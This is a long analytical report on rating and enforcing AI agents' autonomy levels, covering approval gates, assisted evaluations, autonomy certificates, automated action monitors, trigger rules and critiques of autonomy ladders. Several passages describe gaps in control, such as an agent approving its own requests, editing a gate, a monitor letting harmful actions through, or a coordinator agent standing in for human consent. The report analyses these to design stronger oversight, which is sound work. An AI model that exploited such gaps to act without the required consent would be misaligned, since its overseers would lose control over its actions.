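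A company that reviews plans therefore still needs checks at the points where execution can go wrong. For the phishing agent, the analyst might approve a plan to "remove the fraudulent message from all mailboxes" and then check the actual message, sender and number of mailboxes before the agent deletes anything.

None of these experiments tested sampled rechecks, in which a second person reviews a random selection of already approved actions. Rechecks come too late to prevent irreversible harm, but they could show how much the first reviewer misses. The sample has to be large. If the phishing agent is wrong 2% of the time and the analyst catches 70% of its mistakes, a recheck of 200 approved deletions would find about one wrong deletion. If she catches only 10%, it would find three or four. The same analyst could produce either result by chance, so a single sample of 200 is too small to reliably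 tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as she tires. A company could do this with its existing approval logs, although disagreement would also fall if the agent improved. The paper suggests rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI, which would also maintain their manual skills.

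It also proposes that people who oversee an agent shouldn't benefit when its work is approved. Reviewers at the company with the doubling target did benefit, because they were developers in an organisation that measured success by merged pull requests. Each careful review slowed a colleague's progress towards the target and took time from the reviewer's own work towards it.

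## Checking and enforcing the assigned level

A reviewer can check only the actions an agent brings to her. If a company puts its phishing agent at level 5 for deletions, someone has to check whether the agent waits for approval each time and make sure it can't delete anything without approval. Researchers have suggested determining an agent's level by running it with varying amounts of help, reading its code, or rating work it has already done. These methods measure different things, so they can give the same agent different levels.

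### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Capability benchmarks usually record whether an agent finished a task, not how much it consulted anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent has a standby user, either a person or another AI agent. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T, and runs the agent with no user. An agent that reaches T on all the main tasks is L5.
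2. If it falls short, the user starts to approve or reject its proposals, as at L4, and the evaluator runs the tasks again.
3. Each further round adds more involvement, beginning with the advice a user gives at L3, until the agent reaches T.
4. The user keeps a log throughout. The evaluator compares the log from the successful round with the descriptions of the five levels and picks the one that fits.

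An L1 rating takes five rounds, which is expensive. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect, then add help after a failure or remove it after a success.

The result depends on T, the required success rate, which Feng and colleagues leave open. Suppose a coding agent fixes 62% of bugs alone, 81% when a developer approves or rejects its proposals, and 93% when she also advises on the plan. The agent is L5 if T is 60%, L4 if T is 80% and L3 if T is 90%. The result also depends on chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still reach 80% on a 100-task test more than a third of the time.

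The procedure also assumes that help makes an agent more successful. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people's edits to the agent's plan for setting alarms made the agent less successful. An agent that falls just short of T when working alone could do worse in each later round, and the evaluator would then run out of levels without finding one where the agent passes.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much involvement an agent's designers intend, but this test measures the least help the agent needs. The tested level can be higher or lower than the designed one. The bug-fixing agent described earlier is L3 by design because a developer comments on its plan, but in the test it might fix every bug without her comments. If the task ends when the fix passes on the separate branch, the agent needs no help and rates L5. If the task ends with the merge, the agent rates L4 because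 it has to wait at the approval gate until someone consents.

An agent can also need more help than its design allows. Suppose a server agent never consults anyone and repairs only half of the faults it finds. It is L5 by design, but it misses T when it works alone and cannot take advice in later rounds. An evaluator who modified it to accept advice might rate it L2. That low rating would be misleadingly reassuring, because the company runs the unmodified agent, which works without advice.

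Feng and colleagues also write that evaluations should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which is closer to their own definition. The bug-fixing agent asks for comments on every plan, whether or not it needs them, so a log of an ordinary day would show it working at L3. An evaluator could report both the level at which the agent usually works and the least help it needs to succeed.

Neither result shows whether the agent respects a limit. To test an approval gate, the evaluator has to set a job that requires approval, make sure nobody is there to give it, and fail any agent that finishes the job.

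### Reading the agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the ordinary software that calls the model and connects it to tools, without running the agent. The code is scored for the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. This costs less than a trial and can't cause an accident. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check but object that code doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

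The objection is sound for an agent whose model decides when to ask. The code may contain a function for contacting the user, but an engineer can't tell from the code how often the model will use it in doubtful cases.

Inspecting the code can be a better way to check a fixed approval gate than running a trial. If an engineer confirms that the deletion tool runs only after the analyst consents, and that the agent has no other way to delete mail, her finding covers every deletion until someone changes the system. A thousand test runs without an unapproved deletion would show only that such deletions probably happen in fewer than about 0.3% of runs.

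The inspector also needs to know which settings are in use. Users of Claude Code can turn on automatic approval, so two people can run identical code at different levels of autonomy.

### Rating work that people and agents have done

Anthropic applied a third method to its own staff's work in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents figures meant to show outsiders how much AI is doing to build the next version of itself. One of these figures, the R&D Automation Index, uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI.

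According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale starts at AL0, where a task involves no AI. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, then build, test and deploy the solution with no person involved.

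In August 2026, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

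The index covers ordinary work rather than artificial tests, and it doesn't depend on a threshold like T. But it records how staff chose to use Claude, which may differ from what Claude needs and from what it is allowed to do alone. An engineer might approve every command during an AL4 task or look only at the result. The 26% therefore doesn't show how many approval gates were in place.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. In January, Anthropic had also asked Claude to estimate from anonymised transcripts how much autonomy users gave the model (Anthropic, 2026).

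A small bias in the judge could considerably change the measured share of work at AL4, because about 64% of the work is at AL3, one level below. If the judge wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. Leniency is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided the judge rated both months by the same standard.

There is little evidence on whether different raters would assign the same level. The closest evidence comes from Waghmare and Sufi's ratings, which concern reversibility rather than autonomy but also required a judgement on a five-step scale. About half of those ratings changed on review.

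Asking employees instead of a model would also have problems. An earlier Anthropic risk report relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the cited survey results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. In previous research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

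Anthropic could learn more by giving the same work records to its own judge, to people and to another company's model. It would need to compare their agreement with the rate expected by chance, because two raters who each put a random 26% of tasks at AL4 and the rest below it would agree on whether a task was AL4 about 62% of the time.

Epoch AI has called for a detailed public catalogue of AI research tasks, modelled on O\*NET, the US database of occupations. It points out that even with a complete catalogue, someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each task.

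### Autonomy certificates

A company that buys an agent can't usually inspect its code or the seller's work records. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test the agent and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply only to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and one environment. Developers would store it with the agent's other data so that people and other agents could read it.

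The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The autonomy case sets out what the agent must do to count as, say, L3, the evidence that it does so, and the conditions under which the evidence holds. It must show that the agent works at that level and no higher.

The outside body then runs private tests. The developer gets the certificate if the agent behaves as the case describes, and otherwise has to revise the agent, the case or both. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could do this work.

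A change to the agent's specifications or environment can void the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database gives the agent more occasions to ask permission, and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new ways to divide the work. The developer must then apply again, though the issuer could approve a minor change quickly.

A certificate could help developers decide what to test. They would focus on testing long-term planning at L4 and L5, and how the agent decides when to ask for advice at L2 and L3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents from different makers. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit them.

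No organisation is known to issue such certificates, and the tests they would require aren't standard. Lassiter and Bent report that there is no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and they offer their own compendium to fill the gap. Assisted evaluation is a poor basis for the key claim in an autonomy case, because an agent's need for help doesn't determine whether it will ask for help or go ahead without it. The issuer would have to test directly for unapproved actions.

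A single certified level would also hide differences between actions, so the document would be more useful if it listed the permitted level for each kind of action.

Outside testers would need access to material that developers want to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of research rather than an agent's level of autonomy, but it illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

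ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers speed up too. Much like METR's readers, the buyer of a certified agent would receive a conclusion from a tester who has seen the evidence but can't share it.

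Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They would monitor measurements such as the Automation Index, which would let them follow changes over time, whereas a certificate records how an agent behaved during testing.

### Limits outside the model

The easiest way to assign a level is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "ask before deleting mail". A language model will usually follow the instruction, but it is only one of many pieces of text the model processes, and nothing enforces it. If the phishing agent complies 99.9% of the time and handles 2,000 deletions a month, it will carry out about two of them without asking.

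Permissions limit what the agent can do even when it doesn't follow its instructions. The company can let the agent's account read and quarantine mail but not delete it, and give the right to delete to a separate program that acts only when the analyst consents. If the agent misreads its instructions and never asks for consent, it still can't delete the mail.

For this to work, engineers must make the gate cover every tool that can delete mail, including general-purpose ones. The analyst's consent must apply only to the messages and mailboxes she saw, so any change to the list needs fresh consent. The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, edit the gate or extend its own permissions. The company also needs a log that the agent can't alter, or it will have to rely on the agent's account of whether the gate worked.

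A fixed gate can block every purge, but some rules are too vague for it to enforce. An L4 agent, for example, must get approval for every "consequential" action, and a program can't easily identify those. Companies can add an automated monitor that judges each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic does this for its internal research and engineering agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used platform in August 2026. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000, according to Mint.

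A second system reviews what the agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes around 50 to people. Almost everything these agents do is therefore at level 7 or above on the ten-point scale, because a machine checks it and no person consents. The number of blocks shows that the monitor is active, but not how many harmful actions it lets through. The monitor can also misjudge an action, whereas an agent without the necessary permission can't take it at all.

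An advisory agent doesn't need to change anything, so its owner can enforce that limit by withholding write access. An agent that repairs servers needs write access, so its owner can only restrict it, for example to certain machines and a few repairs an hour. Within those bounds, the agent's behaviour still depends on the model, so the owner has to test each new version and keep monitoring it after release.

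### Raising, lowering and ending a level

An agent's level may stop being appropriate when its model, tools or work changes. Some systems adjust the level automatically, like the network agents whose authority rises and falls during operation. Most companies will need written rules stating what evidence justifies raising the level and what requires lowering it.

The review rule from the risk calculation determines how long an agent's track record has to be. If a review costs $4 and catches 70% of mistakes, a company can drop the approval gate once it is confident that the agent's error rate is below the break-even point. The table shows how many independent actions the agent must complete without a mistake to give 95% confidence.

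| Harm from one mistake | Error rate at which review breaks even | Error-free actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1.9% | About 160 |
| $1,000 | 0.57% | About 525 |
| $2,000 | 0.29% | About 1,050 |
| $1 million | 0.00057% | About 525,000 |

An agent that handles 200 deletions a week could, in under three weeks, build enough of a track record to justify removing the gate from deletions where a mistake would cost $1,000. Where a mistake would cost $1 million, it would need about 50 years, so no realistic track record could justify removing the gate.

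These numbers assume that the company learns of every mistake. If it learns only of those the analyst catches, and she misses 30%, the agent needs about 750 deletions with no detected mistakes instead of 525. The company could count mistakes more accurately by having a second person recheck some of the deletions.

Requiring a perfect record would also hold back many agents that deserve a higher level. An agent with a 0.3% error rate is well below the 0.57% break-even rate but has only about a 21% chance of making 525 deletions without a mistake. A longer trial that allows a few mistakes would be fairer.

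The record should also come from the same model, tools and kind of work that the new permission will cover. A thousand correct deletions of obvious fraud are little evidence that the agent will handle payroll notices correctly. If the vendor replaces the model, the count should start again, for the same reason that a change of model can void a certificate. The company could raise the level in steps. For example, it might first let the agent delete mail after a veto window while an analyst is on duty, and later let it delete mail at night.

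Lowering the agent's level requires less evidence than raising it, because a mistaken reduction usually causes only some extra review and delay. If the agent deletes a message without the consent it needed, the company should withdraw the permission at once, since the gate itself has failed. For ordinary mistakes, the company should use a numerical trigger. Suppose the agent makes 800 deletions a month and the company accepts an error rate of 0.5%, or four mistakes. The table compares two triggers.

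| Trigger for lowering the level | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of detecting a doubled error rate in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Seven mistakes | 11% | 69% |
| Nine mistakes | 2% | 41% |

The lower trigger makes sense if the team has enough reviewers to resume handling the approvals at short notice. Otherwise, a false alarm would give the reviewers 200 more requests a week and perhaps create a backlog.

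Agreeing on whether a trigger has been met is harder when the trigger requires judgement. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If a company ties an agent's permissions to such a threshold, it should decide beforehand who makes the final judgement and which level applies while people disagree.

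Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate when the agent or its environment changes, but they don't propose a fixed term. Someone then has to notice the change, which can be difficult if staff gradually start using the agent for different work. A company could add an expiry date so that, for example, permission to delete mail without approval lasts 90 days. If nobody renewed it, the agent would go back to level 5 and the analyst would receive its requests again.

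## Whether autonomy can be ranked on a ladder

Testing and enforcing a level of autonomy makes sense only if levels are a good way to describe an agent's work. Some researchers have argued since at least 2002 that they aren't. Their main objection is that levels divide a job into a human share and a machine share, as if one shrank whenever the other grew. They say that people and machines depend on each other in practice, and that automating part of a job changes the rest of it.

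### Objections to dividing the work

Designers divided work between people and machines long before anyone ranked autonomy. Fitts's 1951 comparison of their strengths later became known as MABA-MABA, from the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that refining such lists can't improve coordination between people and automation, because automation transforms the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines, while the lists only cover how much each side does. They say designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

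When the phishing agent takes over deletions, for example, the analyst gains new tasks. She now has to judge the agent's proposals, learn which genuine notices it tends to mistake for fraud, and explain to colleagues why their mail has disappeared.

This criticism applies more to Fitts's list than to the ten-point scale, which splits single decisions between a person and a machine. But a level on that scale still specifies only what each has the right to do. Level 5 requires the analyst to approve a deletion but doesn't specify what she must know to decide sensibly.

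The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels. It objected that a drone performs many functions at once and may share each of them differently with its operators, so it can be at several levels at the same time. The way the drone and its operators divide the work also changes between take-off, the main part of a mission and landing.

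The board was more worried that the armed services had turned the levels into roadmaps, with each level as a milestone for more advanced software. According to the board, this drew attention away from the displays and tools that let operators check what a drone was doing. It also encouraged brittle designs, which worked in the expected conditions but needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

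In one of its examples, planners had expected drones to fly about 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. This shows that an aircraft without a pilot on board can still need a large crew. It is weaker evidence against autonomy levels, because the board attributes the staffing problem to demand outgrowing the design, which could have happened even if no one had used a scale of levels.

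The board suggested examining a design from three angles instead of using levels. The first is the people who use it, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is the mission's timeline. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as following a plan efficiently versus noticing that it no longer works.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues endorsed the board's conclusion and added seven reasons for it. One is that the levels can't always be ranked, because it can be unclear which of two actions is more autonomous. ExxonMobil's permission ladder has this problem at A1 and A2.

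Another of their reasons is that levels cover how people and machines divide duties but not how they work together. In their account, designers try to give a machine more freedom as it becomes more capable. A capable machine with too little freedom goes underused, and a weak one with too much makes mistakes that nobody has guarded against. But even when freedom and capability match, people may not understand what the machine is doing or be able to predict what it will do next. This problem gets worse as both increase, and neither a capability rating nor a permission level would reveal it.

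Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that automation leaves people with less to do. They cite a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to demand more or faster work. The software company that set out to double its pull requests with AI fits this pattern.

These publications are not independent, because David Woods co-wrote both the 2002 and 2013 articles and the board's report cites his work. Bradshaw and colleagues report no experiment in which designers who used levels produced worse systems than designers who didn't. They are persuasive about what levels leave out, but the claim that levels cause harm still rests mostly on expert opinion.

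### Analysing who depends on whom

Johnson and colleagues noted in 2011 that most methods for getting people and robots to cooperate, including adaptive automation, rely on levels of autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and others later developed an alternative called interdependence analysis. It has four steps:

1. Break the job into subtasks.
2. For each subtask, grade how well each party could do it alone: reliably, less reliably, only with help, or not at all.
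3. Record whether the other party's support would make the work faster, make it more reliable, or be essential.
4. Wherever support is useful, work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about it, and direct it to do.

The table applies a shortened version to an invented example, a design studio whose agent drafts contracts from a project's emails and sends them to clients once the project manager approves.

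| Subtask | Agent | Project manager | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the agreed terms | Needs help, because the client negotiated a new price by phone | Can do it, since she took the call | The agent needs the new price, and she needs to see the source of each term |
| Draft the contract | Can do it, with occasional errors | Can do it slowly | She needs to see changes from the standard text and be able to alter one clause without affecting the rest |
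| Check the liability clause | Unreliable | Can't do it, but the studio's lawyer can | The agent needs to know when to involve the lawyer, and the manager needs to see that he has replied |
| Send the contract | Can do it | Can do it | She needs to see the final text and the recipient, and the agent needs to know exactly what she approved |
| Deal with the client's changes | Can do part of it | Can do it, with the lawyer | She needs to predict which changes the agent will accept alone, and be able to stop it |

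On the ten-point scale, sending the contract is level 5. The agent as a whole would be L4 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, because it works alone until it reaches a consequential action. Both ratings are correct, but neither would help the studio find the most likely mistake. The agent doesn't know about the phone call, so it will draft a neat contract with the old price. The approval gate prevents this mistake only if the manager notices the wrong price in a long document.

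It would be easier for the agent to ask her, before drafting, whether she had agreed to anything outside the emails. Sending would stay at level 5, and the agent's powers would not change.

The table also shows that the wrong person may be approving the contract. The manager can check the price but not the liability clause. Level 5 requires a person's consent, and hers is enough even if the lawyer never sees the contract. The lawyer is also the hardest person to replace, since the manager could do everything else herself if the agent broke down.

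The last row covers what happens after the gate. If the client asks for 60 days to pay instead of 30, the agent might treat this as a minor edit and accept it. The manager approved sending one text, and she may not realise the agent is still negotiating.

Interdependence analysis also has gaps. The agent can send a contract unaided, but someone still has to decide whether it should be allowed to, and the answer will be much like a level of autonomy. The table contains no error rates or costs, so the studio would need the review rule to find out whether the manager's check is worth her time. It also doesn't guarantee that the manager will use what she sees.

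The method also takes a lot of work. Five subtasks, two parties and three questions about observing, predicting and directing make 30 entries, or 45 if the lawyer is added as a third party. That is reasonable for contracts the studio sends every week, but probably too much for a job it will do once.

### Control and automation on separate axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a different assumption behind the ladder, that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both.

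A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control because nobody has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano is low on automation and high on human control, and people would lose the point of the activity if a machine did it for them. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both axes.

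Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control when a task is complex and poorly understood, but he warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on one sensor. The manual didn't mention the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. As examples of preventing excessive human control, he cites safeguards against deadly mistakes, such as the one that stops a pilot from reversing a jet engine's thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

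The two axes can distinguish designs that share a level. For example, two anti-phishing agents might both delete mail at level 7. One sends a report after it deletes each message. The other lets the analyst set rules for what counts as suspect, see why it deleted a message, and restore anything with a click. She has much more control over the second agent, although it asks for her consent no more often than the first.

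However, any single decision still involves a trade-off between human control and automation. If the agent may delete a message without asking, the analyst can no longer prevent that deletion. Shneiderman's examples avoid this trade-off because the person and the machine control different things. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot steadies the movement. Parasuraman and colleagues could describe the same design as low automation of decisions and high automation of actions, so the two-axis model is partly a simpler version of theirs.

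The model is also hard to use for assigning permissions. Its axes have no units or marked steps, so two reviewers could disagree about how much control a restore button provides. The model is more helpful earlier, when a designer has decided to automate something and can still consider how to give its users more control.

Shneiderman disagrees with Johnson and colleagues, who want machines to act more like teammates. He says that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners and should simply support people's work. This dispute matters less for the contract agent, because the studio can list what the manager and the agent need from each other without calling the agent a colleague. Bradshaw and colleagues, who favour the language of teams, agree with Shneiderman that responsibility stays with people.

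### How defenders of levels reply

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Woods in 2008, complaining that their critics had misdescribed the 2000 framework and defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust as things researchers can measure. The framework does address the charge that allocation ignores changes in people's work, since its primary criteria concern how automation affects the people who work with it, but it doesn't go as far as interdependence analysis. A designer who follows the framework would test whether the manager becomes complacent, but could easily miss the phone call.

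Later defenders of levels made a more modest case. Mica Endsley argued in 2018 that choosing a level of automation is still a key part of designing an autonomous system, even if levels are a coarse aid and never fully described teamwork. Kaber suggested extending the models to include teamwork and trust. Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed this suggestion, despite their doubts about using levels to predict performance.

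The Defense Science Board itself says that Sheridan's levels provided a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, and that other people misread them as a roadmap. If so, the fault lies in how the military services used the levels. A company that aims for "level 4 agents by next year" repeats the mistake, because it may raise the level without finding out whether the work gets better.

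The case for ranking autonomy on a ladder is strongest for a single decision. For example, an analyst has the most power to prevent a deletion when the agent must get approval first, less when the analyst can only veto the deletion within a set time, and none when the agent reports it afterwards.

The critics are right about ranking a whole agent, because an agent that makes many decisions can become more autonomous in one while becoming less so in another. If the studio lets the contract agent accept small edits alone but makes it ask about prices before drafting, nobody can say whether its overall autonomy has gone up or down without first deciding how much each change counts.

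### When one agent is another's user

The ten-point scale describes one person and one computer. Many AI systems now consist of several agents that give each other work, which makes it harder to identify whose involvement the level describes.

The studio might replace its contract agent with three: a coordinator, a drafter and a sender. The manager gives the job to the coordinator, which asks the drafter to write a text and then the sender to email it. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI, so the manager is the coordinator's user, and the coordinator is the user of the other two. If the drafter asks the coordinator a question, their roles stay the same, because the drafter didn't make the initial request.

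Suppose the sender has an L4 certificate and must get its user's approval before emailing a contract. Its user is the coordinator, which is also an agent. If the coordinator approves, the contract goes out without any person's consent, even though the sender has behaved exactly as its certificate describes.

A second agent's approval can be useful, and the studio could measure how many mistakes the coordinator catches, just as it could for the manager. But if both agents run on the same model, they may misread the same email in the same way. The coordinator's approval also can't satisfy a law or company policy that requires a human decision.

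Feng and colleagues treat combining agents mainly as an engineering problem. They expect a mixture of levels, or a group of L2 agents that collaborate closely, to work better than a group of only L1 or only L5 agents. This may be good advice for getting agents to cooperate, but it doesn't give the combined system a level or show how involved a person is in it.

Zheng and colleagues assess the capability of the combined system rather than of each agent separately, because interactions between agents can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. They therefore rate ExxonMobil's drilling-data system C4, although each agent in it is C3.

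Having several agents doesn't automatically raise a system's rating. The company's adviser for oil and gas fields also has a supervisor and a group of specialists, but Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 because it sends each question to one suitable specialist instead of planning a chain of work. By the same test, the studio's system would be C4 if its coordinator could turn "get this client signed" into drafting, sending and negotiating.

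This approach would probably catch the missing consent. ExxonMobil's assessors also set a permission level for the whole system. At A3, a human supervisor approves the drilling system's consequential actions. Under a similar rule, the coordinator couldn't stand in for the manager.

But one rating for the whole system doesn't show where the gate is or which agent could get around it. If the drafter also has access to email, it could send the contract without involving the sender. To control problems of this kind, the drilling system passes the user's identity through the supervisor to each tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter. The studio would need both a rating for the system and a list of what each agent can do.

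Rating the combined system also requires someone to be in charge of it. If the client also has an agent, the two companies' agents might exchange edits until they agree. Neither company controls both agents, so neither can assess the pair as ExxonMobil assessed its own agents. An autonomy certificate would help only a little, because it might show the studio that the client's agent is L4 but not whether that agent is authorized to accept a price.

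Another problem is that the definition of a user, read literally, can include an agent. If the client's agent asks the studio's coordinator for a new draft, it becomes a user because it has made an initial request. An approval rule that mentions only "the user" might then let the client's agent approve the studio's contract. The studio can prevent this by naming the people whose consent counts.

An agent's level can also change during a single run. The contract agent might consult the manager about the price, as at L3, and then draft alone until it has to ask for approval, as at L4. After sending the contract, it might answer the client's routine questions without contacting the manager, as at L5. Its certificate would have to allow L5, even though it can't send a contract without permission.

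Zheng and colleagues allow a company to move a system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. They have in mind a company changing the setting as it gains or loses confidence, rather than an agent whose level changes from one step to the next. The Defense Science Board's timeline view is closer to step-by-step change, since it has designers plan for people and software to exchange roles during a mission.

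For the contract agents, the studio could record who requested each action, which level applied to it, and which person, if any, consented. It would also need a rule that permission can't grow as work passes from one agent to another. Otherwise, a coordinator that has to ask before sending a contract could give the job to an agent that doesn't.
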